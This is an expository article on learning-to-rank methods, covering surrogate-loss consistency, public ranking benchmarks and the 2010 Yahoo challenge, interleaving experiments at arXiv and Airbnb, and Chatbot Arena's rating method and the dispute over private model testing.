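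Wang and colleagues designed a tighter bound in which a pair's weight depends on how many places apart its two documents are ranked. For the document at rank 4, the weights for gaps of one, two and three places are 0.369, 0.131 and 0.069, which add up to 0.569.

The new loss's tighter bound didn't always give better rankings. On a public Microsoft dataset, the loss raised NDCG@5 from 0.441 to 0.449 in the older RankLib library. In the newer LightGBM library, it overfitted and scored 0.501, below LambdaMART's 0.507. With LambdaMART's settings, it reached 0.987 on the training queries, compared with 0.642 for LambdaMART. Mixing the two methods' weights gave the best test score, 0.512. Switching to LightGBM and tuning it raised scores far more than changing the loss did.

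The framework also does not guarantee that lowering the loss in one step will lower the cost after the next sort, because Wang and colleagues treat as constant some terms that change whenever the documents change places.

### Whether a surrogate leads to the best ranking

A surrogate loss is consistent with a ranking measure if minimizing it also optimizes the measure, given unlimited data and a scoring function flexible enough to fit anything. In the earlier example of five judges, minimizing the logistic loss put B first instead of A. Those judges disagreed a good deal, so the example doesn't show whether the problem would remain with cleaner data.

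Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, prove that no convex loss of the usual pairwise kind is consistent with pairwise error, even when preferences are low-noise. They call preferences low-noise if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Suppose judges compare three pages as follows.

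| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 4 | 0 |
| A with C | 20 | 8 |
| B with C | 1 | 0 |

A leads C by 12, more than the 4 + 1 required, so the data are low-noise. The best order is A, B, C, which contradicts eight judgments. But the logistic loss is lowest when A scores 1.64, C 0.61 and B 0, which puts C above B even though the only judge who compared them preferred B. B never beat A, so the loss pushes B far below A, while C's eight wins against A keep C closer. Collecting more judgments in the same proportions would not change the result.

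Duchi and his co-authors propose a different loss, which adds up the less preferred item's score minus the preferred item's score for each comparison and penalizes large scores. With a squared penalty, the loss is lowest when each item's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. These differences are 16 for A, −3 for B and −13 for C, which gives the right order. The method works only if the differences agree with every pairwise majority. With the earlier five judges, the difference is 4 for B and 2 for A, so this method also puts B first.

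Listwise losses have the same problem. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, prove that no convex function of the scores, pairwise or listwise, is consistent with pairwise error. Suppose one judge ranks A > B > C, and four others say only that C is better than A. The orders B > C > A and C > A > B tie for best, each contradicting two judgments. A slight change in the data could make either one the only best order, so a consistent loss must come arbitrarily close to its minimum for both.

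A convex loss is then as low at every point on the straight line between the two sets of scores. B scores above C at one end of the line and below it at the other, so they must tie at some point in between. Breaking the tie each way gives two orders that differ only in whether B or C comes first, and at least one of them contradicts three or more judgments. A worse ranking therefore has a loss close to the minimum.

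The same proof covers two common search measures, average precision and expected reciprocal rank. Expected reciprocal rank models a user who reads down the list until a result satisfies them, so it rewards variety. If some people searching for "jaguar" want the car and others want the animal, the best order may alternate between the two. Two results about the car can then be interchangeable as long as one about the animal comes between them. But any straight path from the scores for one of these orders to the scores for the other passes through a worse order.

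DCG is an exception because its best order sorts documents by their expected gain, where the gain is 2^grade − 1. Suppose half the assessors would give one document a 4 and the other half would give it a 0, while all of them would give a second document a 2. Both documents have an average grade of 2, but their expected gains are 7.5 and 3, so the first should rank higher. Squared-error regression can learn this order if its targets are the gains instead of the grades. NDCG also requires dividing the targets by the largest possible DCG for each set of grades, according to *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (2016).

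*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier) proves more generally that whenever some convex loss is consistent with a ranking measure, regression with suitable targets is consistent too. Regression would therefore do as well with enough data, so a more elaborate convex loss is worth using only if it learns from less. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (Dembczynski, 2012) similarly found that, when ranking the possible labels for an item, pointwise logistic and exponential losses were consistent with pairwise error, although their pairwise versions were not.

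These results are limited guidance for a real search engine, because no engine has unlimited data or a perfectly flexible model. When a model cannot fit every grade, regression may make the ranking worse in order to bring the predictions closer to the grades. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* mentions a newer concept, H-consistency, which takes into account the functions a model can represent.

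The problem remains hard even without convexity. Calauzènes and Usunier sampled random mixtures of judgments for eight items and evaluated the rankings by expected reciprocal rank. In nearly 70 percent of cases, more than one ranking could not be improved by swapping neighbours, so a search that moves in small steps can get stuck. Another option is to stop scoring items separately. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) shows that a convex method consistent with pairwise error must learn a number of functions that grows at least with the square of the number of items. This brings back the computation needed to compare every pair, which scoring functions were meant to avoid.

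### Boosted trees, neural rankers and language models

LambdaMART remains a standard choice when each document comes with a list of numerical features. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, uses a default ranking objective based on it, according to the library's documentation. Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022) report in *On Optimizing Top-𝐾 Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* that neural rankers more often use a softmax loss like ListNet's or a smooth approximation of NDCG. They adapted LambdaLoss to measures that count only the top K results, replacing what they call an "unsound heuristic" in the original. Their losses beat the alternatives for neural rankers on the LETOR benchmarks.

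A language model can also rerank the top results of a faster search by reading the text of the query and the candidates. The number of documents in the training loss and the number the model reads at once are separate choices. In the simplest design, the model reads the query with one document and produces a score. Training can still use RankNet's loss on pairs of scores or a softmax over the whole list. Reranking 100 documents then takes 100 independent runs of the model.

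Other rerankers read two documents and choose the better one. They have the same problems as pair classifiers, including cycles and the 4,950 comparisons needed to cover every pair of 100 documents.

A listwise reranker reads a numbered set of documents and outputs their numbers from best to worst. If it learns by ordinary next-word prediction from a correct order, its loss has the same form as ListMLE's, the negative logarithm of the probability of choosing the first document, then the second, and so on. But ListMLE gives each document one fixed score, whereas the language model can rescore the remaining documents after each choice. For the query "jaguar", it can therefore put a page about the animal second because the first was about the car, which is harder for a model that scores each document alone.

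The number of documents that a model can process reliably at once limits this approach. One solution is to use a sliding window. To rerank 100 documents, the model orders the last 20, moves up ten places, orders the next 20, and repeats this until it reaches the top, which takes nine runs. A good document at the bottom can reach first place in a single pass, because the best ten from each window are included in the next. But a document that ranks eleventh in one window is not compared with any above that window, so the result depends on the original order.

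## Testing on public datasets and in the 2010 Yahoo challenge

Researchers compare methods on shared data because theory doesn't establish which loss works best with a limited number of judgments. Until 2007 they had no public dataset for these comparisons. Many papers, including the one that introduced RankNet, reported results on a company's private data, so outsiders could not reproduce them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2007) released *LETOR*, a free package of ranking data with standard features, grades and baseline results, in April of that year. Search companies later published larger datasets from their own engines.

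### What a dataset contains

Each line of a typical dataset gives a document's grade for one query, a number that identifies the query, and the feature vector. Microsoft (2010) shows two lines from its WEB10K dataset, both for query 1. The first document has a grade of 0 and the second has a 2, on a scale from 0 to 4. The first four features count the query words that appear in the document's body, in the text of links to it, in its title and in its URL. They are 3, 0, 2 and 2 for the first document and 3, 3, 0 and 0 for the second. A pairwise method would turn these lines into one preference pair, with the second document preferred.

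Readers can't check that preference by reading the pages, because Microsoft replaced the queries and addresses with ID numbers. Microsoft did explain all 136 features, which include PageRank and click counts, but Yahoo kept even the meaning of its features secret. Olivier Chapelle and Yi Chang write in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* that the company worried competitors would copy its features or train their own rankers on its editors' judgments. Researchers can therefore use these datasets to test a new loss or model, but not a ranker that reads text.

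The table gives the size of each dataset. A document that appears under two queries counts twice.

| Dataset | Released | Queries | Documents | Features | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LETOR 1.0, medical | 2007 | 106 | 16,140 | 25 | 3 |
| LETOR 1.0, government sites | 2007 | 125 | about 1,000 per query | 44 | 2 |
| LETOR 3.0, medical | 2008 | 106 | 16,140 | 45 | 3 |
| LETOR 3.0, government sites | 2008 | 575 | 568,000 | 64 | 2 |
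| LETOR 4.0 | 2009 | 2,476 | 85,000 | 46 | 3 |
| Yahoo set 1 | 2010 | 29,921 | 709,877 | 519 | 5 |
| Yahoo set 2 | 2010 | 6,330 | 172,870 | 596 | 5 |
| Microsoft WEB10K | 2010 | 10,000 | 1,200,192 | 136 | 5 |
| Microsoft WEB30K | 2010 | 31,531 | 3,771,125 | 136 | 5 |
| Istella | 2016 | 33,118 | 10,454,629 | 220 | 5 |

LETOR 2.0, from December 2007, updated the first version. *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets* (Qin and Liu, 2013) describes version 4.0, which was built afresh from new queries and a collection of about 25 million web pages. WEB10K is a random sample of WEB30K. Istella comes from an Italian search engine, and Dato, Lucchese and colleagues released it with *Fast Ranking with Additive Ensembles of Oblivious and Non-Oblivious Regression Trees* (2016).

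### What the LETOR baselines show

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2010) tested eight methods on the seven query sets of LETOR 3.0. The table shows NDCG@10 for four of them. In the home page and named page tasks, each query generally has one correct answer. The topic task is to find the main pages of good sites about a subject.

| Query set | Queries | Regression | Ranking SVM | RankBoost | ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
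| Topics, 2003 | 50 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.312 | 0.348 |
| Topics, 2004 | 75 | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.350 | 0.317 |
| Named pages, 2003 | 150 | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
| Named pages, 2004 | 75 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.691 | 0.812 |
| Home pages, 2003 | 150 | 0.594 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.837 |
| Home pages, 2004 | 75 | 0.646 | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.784 |
| Medical | 106 | 0.411 | 0.414 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The clearest result is that regression did much worse than the Ranking SVM at finding home pages and named pages, scoring 0.12 to 0.21 lower. Both methods used weighted sums, so their different loss functions probably explain much of the gap.

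The comparison between pairwise and listwise methods is less clear. ListNet beat the Ranking SVM on all seven datasets, but its lead on the 2004 named pages was only 0.006. With 75 queries and one right answer each, moving one answer from first place to outside the top ten changes the average by 1/75, or 0.013. RankBoost was slightly ahead of the Ranking SVM on the 2003 named pages and 0.115 behind on the same task a year later. RankNet was not one of the eight methods, so these results give no direct evidence about it.

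Qin, Liu and colleagues counted how often each method beat another across the seven sets, and concluded that listwise methods had an advantage, especially at the top of the list. This count gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.2. The researchers called their results preliminary because they had not tuned the methods fully. Regression and ListNet had no penalty on large weights, and Chapelle and Keerthi later showed that stopping the Ranking SVM's training early had hurt its results. RankBoost could learn nonlinear functions while most of the others could not, so its scores reflect this difference as well as its loss function.

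Results on small datasets did not always carry over to larger ones. Chapelle and Chang cite a 2008 study of SoftRank, a method that optimizes a smooth version of NDCG. SoftRank beat squared-error training by 15.8 percent on public TREC data, but the two methods did about equally well on the researchers' own web search data.

### How the choice of documents affects the test

The first version of LETOR had a flaw in how it selected documents. For each query on government sites, Liu, Xu and colleagues took the top 1,000 documents according to BM25, a word-matching formula, and added any relevant documents that BM25 had missed. Every document from below the top 1,000 was therefore relevant. A ranker could learn to treat a very low BM25 score as a sign of relevance, which would be disastrous in a real search engine. Tom Minka and Stephen Robertson wrote about selection bias in LETOR in 2008, and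 version 3.0 dropped the added documents but still counted every unjudged document as irrelevant.

Yahoo's editors judged every document in its datasets, an average of 24 per query, but these were only the top five results from each of several search engines, collected over time. In set 1, only 22 percent of the documents had the lowest grade, so the data hardly test whether a ranker can reject the many bad pages that a first search returns. Istella's test queries have an average of 319 documents each, including many irrelevant ones.

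Yahoo also sampled queries in proportion to how often people typed them, gave each repeat its own ID, and split the data at random. A popular query could therefore appear in both the training and test data, which would reward a model for memorizing it.

### Expected reciprocal rank

The Yahoo challenge ran from March 1 to May 31, 2010, and ranked its entries by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which assumes that users stop at the first satisfactory result. A result with grade y satisfies the user with probability

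R(y) = (2^y − 1) / 16,

which is 0.9375 for a grade of 4, 0.1875 for a 2 and 0.0625 for a 1. ERR is the average of 1/rank at the stopping point, counting 0 if the user never stops:

ERR = sum over ranks i of (1/i) × R(y(i)) × (product over j < i of (1 − R(y(j)))).

Suppose three results have grades 2, 4 and 1, in that order. The user stops at the first result with probability 0.1875, which adds 0.1875 to ERR. The probability of reaching the second result and stopping there is 0.8125 × 0.9375 = 0.762, and half of that, 0.381, is added. The third result adds only 0.001, because few users get that far. The total is 0.569. Putting the best result first would raise ERR to 0.944.

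ERR is not normalized by the best possible score, so the maximum for a query depends on its documents' grades. Ten documents of grade 2 score 0.38 in any order. Fewer than 2 percent of Yahoo's documents had the top grade, so a score of 0.47 in the challenge could be much closer to the maximum than it looks.

### The challenge and its winners

Track 1 was an ordinary ranking task on set 1, which came from the United States. In Track 2, entrants could use set 1 to improve a ranker for set 2, which came from an Asian country and had only 1,266 training queries. Of 1,055 registered teams, 383 submitted at least one entry. Track 1 received 3,711 submissions and Track 2 received 1,025. Teams could submit every eight hours and saw their scores on a validation set, but the organizers hid the test scores until the end.

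A Microsoft team led by Chris Burges won Track 1 with the system described in Burges, Svore and colleagues (2011), *Learning to Rank Using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models*. The system combined eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank networks and two logistic regression models. The team tried several ways of weighting the twelve models, but adding their normalized scores worked just as well. The table compares the top entries with the organizers' baselines.

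| Track 1 entry | Method | ERR on test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Burges and colleagues | Mostly LambdaMART | 0.4686 |
| Gottschalk and Vogel | Random forests and boosted trees | 0.4679 |
| Parakhin | Not described in the overview | 0.4670 |
| Pavlov and Brunk | Regression with boosted and averaged trees | 0.4668 |
| Sorokina | Boosted and averaged trees | 0.4662 |
| Baseline | Regression with boosted trees | 0.4620 |
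| Baseline | Linear Ranking SVM | 0.4368 |
| Baseline | Text-matching formula | 0.4285 |

The winner's lead over second place was not statistically significant, although its leads over the next three were. The winner beat the regression baseline by only 0.0066, or 1.4 percent. The regression baseline beat the linear Ranking SVM by 0.0252, nearly four times as much. A different measure could also have changed the order at the top, because the validation entry with the best ERR did not have the best NDCG.

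In Track 2, the top three entries were statistically indistinguishable, with scores from 0.4631 to 0.4635. Igor Kuralenok came first with YetiRank, a pairwise method that uses boosted trees and allows for uncertainty in the judgments. Ping Li, in second place, treated the grades as a series of classification problems. The American data helped little, and the fourth-placed entry didn't use them.

Chapelle and Chang had expected advanced ranking losses to make a larger difference. They suggest that some published improvements were due to chance, and that the loss matters most when the model is too simple to fit the data. A weighted sum of features can't fit every grade, so the loss determines which errors it makes. Boosted trees can fit the grades closely enough for squared error to work well. The challenge results don't isolate this effect, because the entries also differed in their features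 and in how many models they combined.

The overview also reports that picking the best of the top ten entries for each query would raise ERR to 0.497, and cites this as evidence of room for improvement. The figure probably overstates that room, because picking the best of ten rankings after seeing the grades would raise the score even if the rankings differed only by chance.

### Neural rankers against boosted trees

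Weak baselines remained a problem after the challenge. In *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?* (2021), Google researchers Qin, Yan and colleagues found that many papers on neural rankers had used LambdaMART from the older RankLib library as a baseline instead of the stronger LightGBM version. The table gives NDCG@5 for both versions and for neural rankers.

| Method | WEB30K | Yahoo set 1 | Istella |
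|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | 0.335 | 0.674 | 0.504 |
| LambdaMART, RankLib | 0.446 | 0.703 | 0.612 |
| Best of five earlier neural rankers | 0.454 | 0.723 | 0.635 |
| LambdaMART, LightGBM | 0.497 | 0.742 | 0.712 |
| New neural ranker | 0.509 | 0.738 | 0.701 |
| Average of several new neural rankers | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.713 |

The best earlier neural rankers beat RankLib but lost to LightGBM on all three datasets, Yahoo, Istella and WEB30K. The new ranker compares the documents for a query with each other before scoring them, and is trained with random noise added to the features. An average of several copies of it roughly matched LightGBM on Yahoo and Istella and significantly beat it on WEB30K.

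The researchers also trained a plain network with different losses on the same features, which is a more direct test of the loss than the challenge or the LETOR baselines. These are the NDCG@5 scores:

| Loss | WEB30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise logistic | 0.469 | 0.645 |
| RankNet | 0.467 | 0.660 |
| LambdaRank | 0.466 | 0.652 |
| Softmax, as in ListNet | 0.482 | 0.671 |

Softmax beat RankNet by 0.015 on WEB30K and 0.011 on Istella. Taking logarithms of the features, which shrinks very large values such as click counts, helped about twice as much. LambdaRank's weights did not improve on RankNet here, though they work well with trees. The paper also cites earlier work in which trees did worse with softmax than with LambdaMART's loss, so the best loss may depend on the kind of model.

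A later paper, *Born Again Neural Rankers*, trains a network to imitate another network's scores, and beats boosted trees on seven of nine measures. *Pretrained Deep Models Outperform GBDTs in Learning-to-Rank Under Label Scarcity* (2024) finds that neural rankers can outperform boosted trees when grades are scarce, because they can first train on ungraded documents. But *An In-Depth Comparison of Neural and Probabilistic Tree Models for Learning-to-rank* (2024) still describes LambdaMART and its successors as leading on datasets of feature vectors.

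### Datasets with text

Datasets that contain only features cannot test rankers that read the query and the page. *The Istella22 Dataset* (Dato, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2022) therefore provides both text and 220 features for 2,198 test queries, and features alone for 55,254 training and validation queries. LambdaMART, which uses the features, reached an NDCG@10 of 0.819, while the best version of monoT5, a language model that reads the text, reached 0.452. Adding monoT5's scores to the features did not improve LambdaMART's rankings.

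The comparison favours LambdaMART because Istella's own engine used the same features to choose the documents that assessors saw. The researchers acknowledge that LambdaMART could partly learn to imitate that engine. MonoT5 is also much weaker than current language models, so the result is weak evidence of how those models would perform.

The older datasets remain useful for repeatable tests of losses, tree methods and scoring speed that need little compute. WEB10K is also available on OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning data, as a generic numeric table with five classes. Research on ranking with hand-made features has continued on newer collections. *Blending Learning to Rank and Dense Representations for Efficient and Effective Cascades* (2025) trains a forest of decision trees on 253 such features and signals from a neural network, using passages from MS MARCO, a large public collection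 that includes the text.

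## Testing on live users by interleaving

Public datasets measure how well a ranker reproduces assessors' grades, which may differ from what users want. To learn which of two rankers users prefer, a company can run an A/B test, showing ranker A's results to one group of users and ranker B's to another, then comparing how often each group clicks or buys. Interleaving, which usually needs far less traffic, merges the two rankings into one results page and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result.

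### Why separate groups reveal so little

In most searches, the choice of ranker makes no difference, because the user would find a good result with either ranker or with neither. Suppose that of every 1,000 searches, 495 would succeed with both rankers, 485 with neither, 15 only with B and 5 only with A. B then succeeds in 51 percent of searches and A in 50 percent. An A/B test needs about 78,000 searches for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Its two groups contain different people with different queries, and chance variation between them easily hides a gap of one percentage point. If it were possible to see how each search would turn out with both rankers, about 1,600 searches would be enough, because the 980 in every 1,000 that come out the same would no longer add noise to the comparison.

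A blended page approximates that ideal test by showing the same person both rankers' results for the same query. The blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) also relays an explanation from the researchers who compared the two designs, that users find it easier to express a relative preference. In an A/B test, someone who sees a poor page may lower their standards and click anyway, as people did in the eye-tracking study, so a poor ranker can get almost as many clicks as a good one. On a blended page, that person also sees the better results and can click those instead.

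Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, show that a simple form of interleaving is more efficient than A/B testing when the relevance of a result affects whether users stop reading. One likely reason is that a relevant result from one ranker can end the search before the user reaches the other ranker's results, which widens the gap in clicks.

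### Balanced interleaving

Joachims used balanced interleaving for his Striver tests. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first. The program then alternates between the two lists, moving down one place each turn and skipping any result already on the page.

Suppose ranking A is a, b, c, d and ranking B is b, e, a, f. If A goes first, the program adds a from A and b from B. A's next result is b, which is already on the page, so A loses that turn and the program adds e from B. The finished page is a, b, e, c, d, f. If B goes first, it is b, a, e, c, f, d.

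To credit the clicks, the program finds the lowest clicked result on the page and looks up its rank in both original lists. The better of those ranks is k, and the ranking with more clicked results in its own top k wins. Suppose the user clicks on b and e. The lowest clicked result is e, which is second in B and absent from A, so k = 2. A's top two results, a and b, include one clicked result, while B's top two, b and e, were both clicked, so B wins the query.

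Over many queries with clicks, a common summary is

(A's wins + half the ties) / (all queries with clicks) − 0.5.

If A wins 40 percent of the queries, loses 30 percent and ties 30 percent, the result is 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.50 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points in A's favour. If the rankers were equally good, a split of 400 to 300 over 1,000 queries would be very unlikely, but a gap at least as wide as 40 to 30 over 100 queries would occur more than a quarter of the time.

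Balanced interleaving can favour one ranker even when users click at random. Suppose ranker A returns a, b, c, d and ranker B returns b, c, d, a, which is the same list with the first result moved to the end. The user sees either a, b, c, d or b, a, c, d, depending on the coin toss. The table shows which ranker wins if the user clicks on a single result.

| Clicked result | Rank in A | Rank in B | k | Winner |
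|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 1 | A |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 | B |
| c | 3 | 2 | 2 | B |
| d | 4 | 3 | 3 | B |

If a user picks one of the four at random, B wins three times out of four. Small changes to a ranker often produce nearly identical lists like these, so the problem also occurs in practice.

### Team-draft interleaving

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims introduced team-draft interleaving in 2008, in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* It works like two captains picking teams:

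1. Toss a coin to decide which ranking picks first in this round.
2. That ranking adds its highest result not yet on the page, and the result joins its team.
3. The other ranking does the same.
4. Start a new round with a new coin toss.

The ranking whose team gets more clicks wins the query. In the example with clicks on b and e, B picks b in the first round and e in the second, whichever side goes first. Both clicks therefore count for B, which wins two to zero.

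With the shifted lists, a always joins A's team and b always joins B's. In the next round, whichever ranking picks first takes c, and the other takes d. Each team is equally likely to get c or d, so random clicks favour neither ranker.

This fairness can make the test less sensitive. If every user wants c, B is the better ranker because it puts c second instead of third. But the coin toss gives c to each team half the time, so the test will end in a tie however many people take part.

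### Checking the method against known differences

Testing a click measure requires rankers whose order of quality is already known. Radlinski and his co-authors produced them by making the search engine of arXiv.org, an archive of scientific papers, progressively worse. In one series, they swapped two of the top five results with results from ranks 7 to 11, then swapped four. In another, they removed the special weights for fields such as the title, then also shuffled the top results.

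They showed these rankings to separate groups of users and calculated eight absolute measures, including the number of clicks, how often users reformulated their queries and how often they left without clicking. None of these measures reliably reflected the known order of quality, but both forms of interleaving did.

The result shows that interleaving can detect a difference when a site has too little traffic for an A/B test to do so. The site's traffic was modest, so absolute measures may still work at a larger scale. The damage was also fairly severe, whereas a search company usually wants to detect much smaller changes.

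In 2012, Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues combined data from Yahoo, Bing and arXiv.org in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*. They found that interleaving generally agreed with assessors about which ranker was better. They also made interleaving more sensitive by learning how much credit to give different kinds of clicks.

Radlinski and Nick Craswell estimated in 2010 that detecting very small differences between rankers took about 5,000 queries with assessors' judgments, or about 50,000 interleaved searches. With ten documents to label per query, assessors working at the median speed in *Here or There* would need about 88 hours to judge the 5,000 queries, while a large search engine handles 50,000 searches very quickly. In the same 2010 study, NDCG agreed with interleaving better than the other standard offline measures did. *Learning from User Interactions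 with Rankings* (2020) reports that interleaving can be up to 100 times more efficient than A/B tests of similar outcomes. It also describes multileaving, which blends more than two rankings so that one experiment can compare several rankers.

### Interleaving bookings at Airbnb

Online shops care more about purchases than clicks, but purchases are rarer. Airbnb's users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking, so its A/B tests take weeks. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of team-draft interleaving that the company has used in more than a hundred experiments.

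The program tosses one coin at the start and then takes the next available listing from each ranking. If the two listings differ, they form a pair, and the coin decides their order. If they are the same, the listing goes on the page without a team. When a user books a listing, its team gets credit for each time the listing appeared in that user's searches during the experiment, because earlier views may have influenced the decision.

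Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving experiments with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same rankers. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82 percent of the time, and their estimated effects had a correlation of 0.6. Some disagreement is inevitable, since A/B estimates are noisy too. Interleaving needed about a fiftieth as much traffic as A/B testing. Amazon had earlier reported a 60-fold gain, based on ten A/B tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one deliberately bad ranker moved a random listing to the top of the page. The A/B test took weeks to give a conclusive result, while interleaving detected the harm from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic.

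In one case at Airbnb, interleaving and an A/B test disagreed about a new ranker that gave up some booking probability to serve another goal. Bookings did not change in the A/B test, but the new ranker clearly lost in interleaving, because users saw its listings next to more attractive ones from the old ranker and chose the old ranker's. The same problem affects any ranker that arranges the page as a whole, such as one that mixes cars and animals in the results for "jaguar", because merging its list with another destroys the arrangement being tested.

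Airbnb therefore also uses a method in which each user sees results from only one ranker. The program also runs the other ranker and records where it would have placed the listing the user booked. If ranker A showed the listing in tenth place and B would have put it second, the booking is evidence for B. In 30 experiments, the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results and needed about a fifteenth of the traffic. The method can mislead when one ranker makes much better use of a user's recent activity, because that ranker can use clicks on the other ranker's results.

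Airbnb uses both methods to choose which rankers deserve an A/B test, not to replace the A/B test.

### What a blended page cannot measure

Interleaving shows which ranker users prefer but not whether either is good. A margin of 5 points does not translate directly into extra revenue or fewer abandoned searches. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to define a meaningful interleaving measure for revenue.

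People decide what to click from the title and summary, before they have read the page, so a ranker that favours catchy titles can win an interleaving comparison without returning more useful pages. Counting only clicks followed by a long visit reduces this problem, but it misses some good pages that answer a question in seconds.

Interleaving also cannot measure long-term effects. Everyone in the experiment sees a mixture of the rankers' results, so no group uses one ranker alone for months, and the company cannot learn whether that ranker would make users return more often or cancel fewer subscriptions. An A/B test can measure this if it runs long enough.

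### Dueling bandits

The result of an interleaving test can also train the ranker. Yue and Joachims (2009) set out the method in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In an ordinary bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an option and receives a numerical reward, whereas in a dueling bandit problem it chooses two options and learns only which one won.

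When the scoring function is a weighted sum, the program creates a challenger by moving a copy of its current weights a short distance in a random direction. It then interleaves the rankings from the two sets of weights for the next query. If the challenger wins, the program moves the current weights a smaller distance in the same direction. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged and tries another direction.

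Suppose the weights are (1, 0.5), the random direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the challenger is half a unit away, at (1.3, 0.1). If the challenger wins and the weights move a tenth of a unit toward it, they become (1.06, 0.42). A single query is weak evidence, so many updates go the wrong way. But better challengers win more often than worse ones, so the weights tend to improve over many queries.

While the system learns, users see some results from inferior rankers. Yue and Joachims measure how much worse these rankers are than the best one, and call it regret. For each query, they take the probability that the best ranker would beat each of the two rankers on the page, subtract 0.5 from each, and add the results. If the best ranker would beat the current ranker 55 percent of the time and the challenger 60 percent, the regret for that query is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The aim is to keep total regret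 low by trying enough challengers to find improvements without showing users many bad ones. The definition of regret needs a best ranker, which may not exist if user preferences form a cycle.

### Side-by-side votes on chatbots

Chatbot answers are hard to interleave, because alternating sentences from two models would make no sense. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023, shows the answers side by side instead. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people cannot judge a model by its reputation (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

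These votes avoid some of the guesswork in reading clicks, since voters state their preference after seeing both answers. But voting takes more effort than clicking, and the people willing to do it are not typical users. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

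The leaderboard gives each model a Bradley-Terry score by minimizing the logistic pairwise loss on the votes. It can fit each score directly, without features, because the Arena has few models and thousands of votes for each. Votes on pairs that the site shows often get less weight, so that frequent match-ups don't dominate. The scores use the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1:

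P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64 percent of the time, and a 10-point lead only 51.4 percent.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons, using a search engine to verify facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 percent of the time, and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. Voters sometimes missed factual errors, which seems to have helped weaker models. The voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81 percent of comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 87 and 89 percent.

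One score per model also hides differences between tasks. When another version of GPT-4 judged the answers, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97 percent of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53 percent of those about film recommendations. Each sample had only 30 prompts, but the gap is large. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues against relying on a single overall ranking. Someone choosing a model for one kind of work would do better to look at votes on similar prompts.

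### The dispute over private testing

The Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. They argue that developers who test many variants and publish only the best score inflate their ranking. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

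A developer can gain from this because the chosen variant may really be better at winning votes or may have had a lucky run. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing skill and found that testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, counts only the gain from luck and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

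A simple calculation supports LMArena's figure for luck alone. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high, or a little over two standard errors. The larger estimate also includes real differences between variants, so the two sides are largely measuring different things.

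A little luck can change a model's place in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error overlap, but a developer free to publish only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought the Arena's first response skipped the main issue, which was that the rules reward developers for submitting many variants and hiding the weaker scores. LMArena says any developer may test several variants, subject to capacity. It has promised that if more than ten models were in testing at once, it will mark a score as provisional until the model collects 2,000 new votes after release. New votes will remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of choosing the variant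 that best suits the Arena's voters.

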